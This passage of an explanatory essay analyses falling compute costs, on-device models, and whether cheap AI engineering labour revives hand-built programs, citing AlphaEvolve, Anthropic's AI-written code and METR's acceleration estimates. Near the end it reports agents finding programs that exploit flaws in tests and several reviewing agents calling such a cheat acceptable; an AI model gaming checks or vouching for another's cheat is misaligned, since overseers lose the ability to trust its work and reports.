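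The threefold figure is what remains after other explanations are accounted for, so it includes the effects of distillation, mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better kernels. It also depends on which models they count. When they included every open-weight model in the science data, the price fell only 1.2-fold a year, a smaller drop than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. They suggest that many developers were optimising for something other than price, such as speed.

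Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. This doesn't contradict the fall in prices, because the best model gets a higher score each year. With made-up numbers:

| Cost of running the benchmark | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score of year 0 | $10 | $2 | $0.40 |
| Best score of year 1 | Out of reach | $50 | $10 |
| Best score of year 2 | Out of reach | Out of reach | $250 |

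If the price of any given score falls fivefold each year while the price of the best available score rises fivefold, someone with a fixed budget of $10 gets the best score of year 1 a year late and the best score of year 2 two years late. Her models improve half as fast as the best models. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the science questions improved about half as fast at a fixed cost as they did among the best models. Rising spending mattered much less in mathematics and software. The estimates for the best models are rough, since only five to seven models set records on each benchmark.

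The philosopher Toby Ord expects the burden of inference costs to last. He argues that reinforcement learning improves models mostly by teaching them to make good use of longer answers, and that developers can't spread the cost of a long answer over many users as they can the cost of training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given ability falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Scoring 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Because the later model cost more per token, the total cost fell only about threefold, but that is still a fivefold fall at a yearly rate. Both views seem right to me, since Ord is describing people who always want the best model, and Epoch AI is describing people who are satisfied with last year's.

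Prices per token are a poor measure of this, though they also fell. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price dropped from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, a fall of about fourfold a year. The Silicon Data index that Phillips cites fell by more than half between late May and late October 2026. Some of that drop came from caching, in which a provider keeps the results of processing earlier text and charges much less when an agent sends the same text again.

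Training costs may split in the same way. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a scenario in which training a leading model costs $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while matching the previous generation costs closer to $5 million.

### Devices with fixed limits

Running a model on a phone adds no charge per token, but the phone's memory is fixed. Suppose the phone can read 60 gigabytes a second from memory and must read the whole model to write each token. A 3-billion-parameter model takes up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so the phone can write at most 10 tokens a second. At 4.5 bits, the model takes up 1.7 gigabytes and the limit rises to about 36. Apple went further in 2025 with an on-device model that stores most of its roughly 3 billion parameters at 2 bits each.

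Cheaper compute in data centres still improves the models that run on phones, because developers can train a small model for longer or distil it from a larger one. But the Chinchilla formula implies that a model with fewer than about 9 billion parameters could never match the 70-billion-parameter model in the first example, however much text it trained on. Better training methods lower that threshold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the performance of leading models becomes available on consumer hardware within about a year, although a good gaming PC has far more memory than a phone. Epoch AI also warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than in general use.

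Matsuoka describes a historic surge in memory prices in 2026, driven by the AI boom. Phone makers buy from the same few manufacturers as data centres, so they have to charge more or fit less memory. This makes quantisation more valuable, since the 4.3 gigabytes it saves on a 3-billion-parameter model is more than half the memory of an 8-gigabyte phone. Mixture-of-experts designs become less attractive on phones because they save arithmetic by using more memory. Phones could also send more requests to a data centre, but that requires a connection.

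Robots also have to react quickly. A robot that adjusts its movements 200 times a second has five milliseconds for each adjustment. If its processor reads memory at 60 gigabytes a second, it can read only 0.3 gigabytes in that time, enough for 300 million parameters at 8 bits each. For this reason, the robot company Figure split the work between two models in its 2025 Helix system. A model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and instructions 7 to 9 times a second, and a model with 80 million parameters controls the movements 200 times a second.

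Microcontrollers, the tiny processors in appliances and sensors, often have only a few hundred kilobytes of memory. A standard test network for recognising spoken keywords on these processors takes up about 50 kilobytes. These small, specialised networks still learn from examples, as does Stockfish's small network, which runs on ordinary processors.

Low precision can work for small networks too, though they usually need retraining. *Characterizing the Impact of NVFP4 Quantization for Low-Power Edge AI Deployment* (2026) found this for several image recognition networks. *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026) tested a small network that identifies sleep stages from brain activity. Rounding it to 4 bits lowered its score by 3.04 percentage points, and retraining reduced the drop to 0.69 points.

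The developers of these devices can do the computation-heavy learning elsewhere and copy the result onto the device, as Moravec foresaw for robots. Constant computation on the device therefore doesn't force them back to human knowledge, although Sutton's essay might suggest that it does.

### Where domain knowledge survives

Engineered efficiency differs from engineered knowledge in what would force the engineers to start again. A kernel needs rewriting for a new chip but not for a new subject, and the same 4-bit formats work for mathematics and for brain activity. Nearly all the techniques in this section carry over to new subjects in this way, as did the ones DeepSeek developed when it was short of chips.

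Sparse attention passes less clearly, because it builds in a little knowledge about text. DeepSeek's models always keep detailed information about the most recent tokens, which builds in the assumption that nearby words matter most. Convolution builds in a little knowledge about images in much the same way.

Speech recognition often relies on processing designed around human hearing. Before sound reaches a keyword-detection network on a microcontroller, a program usually splits it into frequency bands, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones because people distinguish low pitches more finely. OpenAI's Whisper, which learned from 680,000 hours of audio, uses similar bands. Other networks have learned directly from raw sound, so the bands aren't essential. But they take very little computation and leave the network with less to process, so cheaper compute gives developers little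 reason to remove them.

Elsewhere, learned networks are increasingly replacing hand-written knowledge, even on small devices. The sleep network reads the raw electrical signal, whereas human experts look for particular waves and rhythms. In January 2026 Figure announced that a network with 10 million parameters had replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code for controlling its robot's body. A network that small needs very little computing power to run, but training it in simulation took much more, and cheaper compute helped with that.

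The driving system that Nvidia supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a learned network to drive the car and a separate, conventionally engineered system as a safeguard. Engineers can inspect and directly test a rule about braking distance, which is much harder to do with a network. Cheaper compute may improve the learned driver and allow more simulated testing, but it doesn't remove the need to show a regulator why the car will stop.

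## If AI makes engineering labour cheap, do hand-built systems return?

Cheap AI labour brings back some specialised programs, but AI agents write them, and few of these programs encode human expertise. A few have replaced learned models, while most make a learned model cheaper to train or run.

### The case for a return

If general methods won because engineering labour was expensive, they should lose some of their advantage once it becomes cheap. A set of rules for one factory or tax office might take ten years of skilled work, and hardly anybody will pay for that if a general model does the job tolerably well. If AI agents can do the same work in a week for a few thousand dollars, the rules become affordable again. Rules written as a short program also run on almost any processor and give the same answer every time, and an engineer can read them to find a mistake.

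In the crossover model, the general route cost $1 million in year 12 and the hand-engineered route cost $2 million. If AI agents cut the cost of the hand-engineered route to $200,000, it would cost one-fifth as much as the general route, which would have been cheaper for only two years.

### The wage of an AI engineer

An AI engineer's wage is a bill for compute:

cost of a task = compute the agent uses × price of compute

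Suppose a system takes n engineering tasks to build, an agent uses q units of compute for each, and the general route needs C units. At a compute price of r:

cost of general route ÷ cost of AI-built route = (C × r) ÷ (n × q × r) = C ÷ (n × q)

If AI does the engineering, the price of compute, r, cancels out of the comparison. Each halving of r made the general route twice as attractive when engineers were human, but with AI engineers it halves the cost of both routes and gives developers no reason to switch. The falling price of compute, Sutton's "ultimate reason", then stops affecting the choice, which depends instead on how efficiently agents work. More expensive chips wouldn't bring back hand-built rules either. The 28% rise in B200 rents in 2026 would have raised the cost of running AI engineers by about as much as it raised the cost of training.

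The cancellation is exact only if people do none of the work. Suppose the AI-built system in the example also needs $100,000 of human review:

| Price of compute | General route | AI-built, no human work | AI-built, with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| One half | $500,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| One quarter | $250,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
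| One eighth | $125,000 | $25,000 | $125,000 |
| One sixteenth | $62,500 | $12,500 | $112,500 |

If people still have to review the hand-built system, the general method catches up after the price of computing halves three times. The argument that cheaper computing favours general methods therefore still applies, in proportion to the human work that hand-built systems still need. If the general method also needs human work, it catches up later or not at all.

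An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 gives a rough idea of what AI engineering labour costs. AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. If the researchers each worked 40 hours and cost $250 an hour (a guess), the human attempt cost $20,000, so the agents achieved far more for similar money. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

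The wage varies greatly with the task. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that when a computer can easily check the result, agents can often finish work that would take the best experts many months, at much less than the human cost. Agents did much worse at work that is hard to check or conceptually tricky. For some of those tasks q is effectively infinite, as C was for vision in 1976.

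Agents also keep getting more efficient. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of any given AI ability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. In the faster version of the crossover model, the cost of the general route falls about 4.2-fold a year. If both rates held, the cost of AI-built systems would fall relative to the general route by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4 each year. This is a serious argument for a revival of hand-built systems, though it depends on benchmark results carrying over to the messier work of building a system.

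### Programs that machines have written

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searches for programs. A language model proposes changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes.

AlphaEvolve's clearest success against a learned model came in Google's data centres, where a scheduler decides which machine runs each job. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs, even if some of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for judging how well a job fits a machine, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity compared with the existing rule. DeepMind chose the formula over a network trained by reinforcement learning because the formula performed better and engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behaviour.

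Most of AlphaEvolve's other industrial results help train or run learned models. It made a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. A Berkeley team later used a similar open-source program to improve how a mixture-of-experts model spreads its work across GPUs. The resulting code rearranged the work about five times as fast as the best version the team compared it with.

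AI-written kernels also improve efficiency, which makes general methods cheaper to run. The AVO agent's attention kernels are slightly faster than both FlashAttention-4 and Nvidia's own, and attention is part of the general model. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small network as much as it can while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

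World models written as code are closer to a replacement. A world model predicts what will happen after each action, and developers usually train a network to do this. In 2025, a DeepMind team had a language model write a game's rules as a Python program from a description and some example games. An ordinary search program then used the code to look ahead. In nine of ten games, this combination matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The code replaced the language model as the player, although the language model had written it. Board games suit this approach especially well because people can state their rules completely.

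Language models now do some of the feature design that experts used to do for tables of data. In CAAFE, a system introduced in 2023, the model takes a description of the data and writes code that calculates new columns, such as a ratio of two existing ones. The system keeps a column only if it improves the predictions. CAAFE improved results on 11 of 14 data sets and raised the average score from 0.798 to 0.822 on a measure where 1 is perfect. A Transformer made the final predictions, so the features helped a learned model. But they still resemble traditional engineered knowledge, because the language model uses what people have written about medicine or credit to select columns that might matter.

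The largest body of machine-written knowledge is in mathematics. Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. A team led by Georges Gonthier took six years to formalise a single early part of it, finishing in 2012. Axiom's agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Their library didn't replace a learned model, but it can support one by supplying results that an AI prover can build on and proofs that it can learn from.

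Cheap labour has therefore made hand-style code much more common, but such code has displaced learned models only in a few places, where the task is exact and an automatic test can score the result. Learned models have also displaced code. Figure's robot network replaced more than 100,000 hand-written lines in early 2026, when coding agents were already cheap.

### What cheap code did inside Anthropic

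Anthropic is the best-documented example of a company where AI does engineering work cheaply. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

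Other measures of productivity are no easier to trust. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In METR's own early 2025 trial, open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. When developers from that trial took part in a later one, they finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the later trial probably missed some of the largest gains because of which developers and tasks remained in it.

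Greenblatt suggests that staff overestimate the benefit because they now do more of the tasks that suit AI, including some that weren't worth doing before. In April 2026 he estimated that AI sped up engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI by a factor of 1.6, but overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2, because research also needs compute and good ideas.

METR's assessment in November put the acceleration much higher, at 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the trend from March 2024 until then.

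The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

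METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

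As Anthropic describes this work, its cheap engineering labour mostly goes into building, running and repairing general models rather than writing rules to replace them. A company that sells a general model is very unlikely to revive hand-built systems, so its example is weak evidence against a revival. But it does show that a developer with plenty of cheap labour can find valuable uses for it within general methods.

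### How much of the acceleration was compute?

Cheap engineers may also have led Anthropic to use more compute. Tadepalli builds his reply to METR on this possibility. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. In the Redwood Research formula, with L for labour and C now standing for R&D compute:

software progress ∝ (K × L)^0.55 × C^0.45

The progress from one more unit of compute is proportional to (K × L ÷ C)^0.55. When K rises, extra compute becomes more valuable because researchers have more ideas ready to test. If the price per unit of compute stays the same however much the company buys, the company gains by buying more until C has also risen K-fold, and progress then rises K-fold too. When K is 2, faster researchers multiply progress by 1.46 and the extra compute multiplies it by 1.37.

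On a logarithmic scale, that is a split of 55% to 45%. If AI and the compute bought to go with it together account for METR's 80% of the acceleration, AI directly contributes 44%, the extra compute contributes 36%, and other causes contribute the remaining 20%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the same figures. It also quotes a researcher METR interviewed, who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

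METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs account for only a minority of R&D compute spending. A company could therefore greatly expand its experiments without speeding up the growth of its final runs.

Tadepalli's weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term capacity in 2026, and every chip it moves to research is one it can't use to serve customers. When extra compute gets more expensive, the company buys less of it and AI deserves more of the credit. But he calculates that the price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling before AI's share reached 80%. Market rents rose much less than that in 2026, although a company that needs a huge amount of compute at short notice may pay far more than the market rate.

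Anthropic's compute spending gives another reason to doubt that compute explains the acceleration. It grew roughly fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to figures from You and Epoch AI. From then to the third quarter of 2026, it grew a little under fivefold a year, and some of the increase went to higher rents. The earlier pace of progress already relied on steady growth in compute, so compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before, and growth in total spending did not rise by much. Research compute may have grown faster than the total, but nobody outside Anthropic can check that yet. Tadepalli has therefore shown how compute could explain much of the acceleration, but not that it did.

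The answer affects how productive AI labour must be to double the pace of progress. Cotra calculates that if research compute followed its old path, AI would have had to speed up Anthropic's researchers about four- to ninefold, and perhaps tenfold by now because the easier improvements are gone. If research compute rose in step with the researchers' productivity, a two- to threefold gain would have been enough at first. In a July 2026 analysis, METR estimates that R&D runs twice as fast when researchers work about 3.5 times as fast. The Redwood formula gives the same number with compute held fixed, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2.

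The dispute is partly about how to divide credit between AI researchers and compute. Anthropic might not have wanted the extra compute without the AI researchers, and they would have achieved less without it. In this model, cheap labour also makes compute more valuable, which matters more to the argument that hand-built systems will return. If engineers become cheap, a developer has a reason to run more experiments on general methods. The argument for a return assumes that she will instead use the engineers to avoid needing compute.

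### A late arrival of reinforcement learning

Cheap AI labour may not be the main cause of faster AI progress. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI dates the speedup among the industry's best models to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with more reinforcement learning. AI agents were too weak then to be a plausible cause.

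The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their twofold acceleration came in late 2025. The industry as a whole did not speed up twice, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models fits this explanation well, because the trend for those models already contains the earlier acceleration.

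A third possibility is one unusually large model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in pace, could explain the scores of the public models alone. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that explanation out. Those scores are weaker evidence against nostalgebraist, who also expects a lasting increase in pace.

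Progress in 2027 should help distinguish the two remaining explanations. If Anthropic sped up because reinforcement learning arrived late, its progress should settle at the new pace, as OpenAI's did. If AI labour caused the speed-up, better agents should keep increasing the pace unless compute or ideas run short. For now, it seems likely that AI labour contributed, but people outside Anthropic probably can't tell how much.

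### What cheap labour does not fix

Some knowledge can't be written down as rules, however cheap engineering labour becomes. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell, and his standard example was recognising a face. AI agents have the same difficulty. A model can recognise a cat in a photograph, but it has no list of rules for cats to copy into a program. It can, however, label a million photographs and train a small network on them. In fields such as vision and speech, cheap engineering is therefore more likely to bring back specialised models that still learn from data than hand-written rules.

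The evidence on upkeep is more mixed. Greenblatt finds that AI-written code is generally sloppier and less reliable than human code, and that more often nobody understands how it fits into the larger system. But agents can also test and repair code with little human labour. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. If agents had done the maintenance, the Stockfish project might reasonably have kept its hand-written formula for the 2 Elo it added.

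People still have to approve the changes, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than staff can read it. Wherever a person must read a system's code and take responsibility for it, part of the old cost remains, like the $100,000 in the example above.

Rules are also brittle because they interact. Deep Blue's 8,000 features could form about 32 million pairs, and a change to one could upset its balance with any other. Agents can run far more tests than a human team, but a test covers only situations that somebody thought of or recorded. A search through thousands of candidate programs may also find one that exploits a flaw in the test. Greenblatt reports cases where several agents reviewed such a cheat and all claimed it was acceptable.

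The most serious objection concerns what else the same compute could do. An agent that can write a program for a task can often just do the task. Writing the program is worthwhile only if people use it often enough:

uses needed = compute to write and maintain the program ÷ compute saved per use

If an agent uses $500 of compute to write a program, and using the general model for the same job costs one cent each time, the program pays for itself after 50,000 uses. Cheaper chips reduce both costs by the same proportion, so the break-even point doesn't change. A data-centre scheduler makes 50,000 decisions quickly, but a question about one unusual contract may never come up again.

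AI-built programs should therefore return for exact tasks that people repeat constantly, and for devices too small to run a general model. They are much less useful where each case is different, as in many chatbot requests. An agent may still write a short program for a single calculation and then discard it. This avoids upkeep, but the user relies on a general model to write the code.

### Is program search a general method?

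AlphaEvolve combines learning and search, Sutton's two families of general methods. A learned model proposes programs, and a search keeps the best. The same procedure works on schedulers, kernels and open problems in mathematics, and more compute lets it try more candidates. On this view, its successes confirm the bitter lesson, even when it produces a page of readable rules that beats a neural network.

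This seems right about how the programs are made, since nobody at Google knew the scheduling formula before the search found it. In his essay, Sutton does not require a discovery to be a network.

However, if any system that a machine builds counts as a win for general methods, no amount of AI-written code could count against the lesson. A stricter version of the lesson is that human hints matter less as the search gets more compute. One could test this by running the same search with and without expert advice, at several compute budgets, and checking whether the gap in performance closes. If the advice helped as much at every budget, engineered knowledge would still be useful inside a general method.

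These searches also start with a lot of human knowledge. The language models learned to program from code that people wrote, and CAAFE's features draw on what people have published about each subject. An untrained model proposing random changes to a scheduler would rarely produce a program that runs.

People also still decide what counts as success. Google's engineers had to define what made a schedule good before AlphaEvolve could search for one, and Anthropic's researchers wrote the scoring rules for their agents. As agents make programs cheaper, more of the remaining human work goes into those definitions, and an expert who knows exactly what a good result looks like may become more valuable than one who knows how to produce it.
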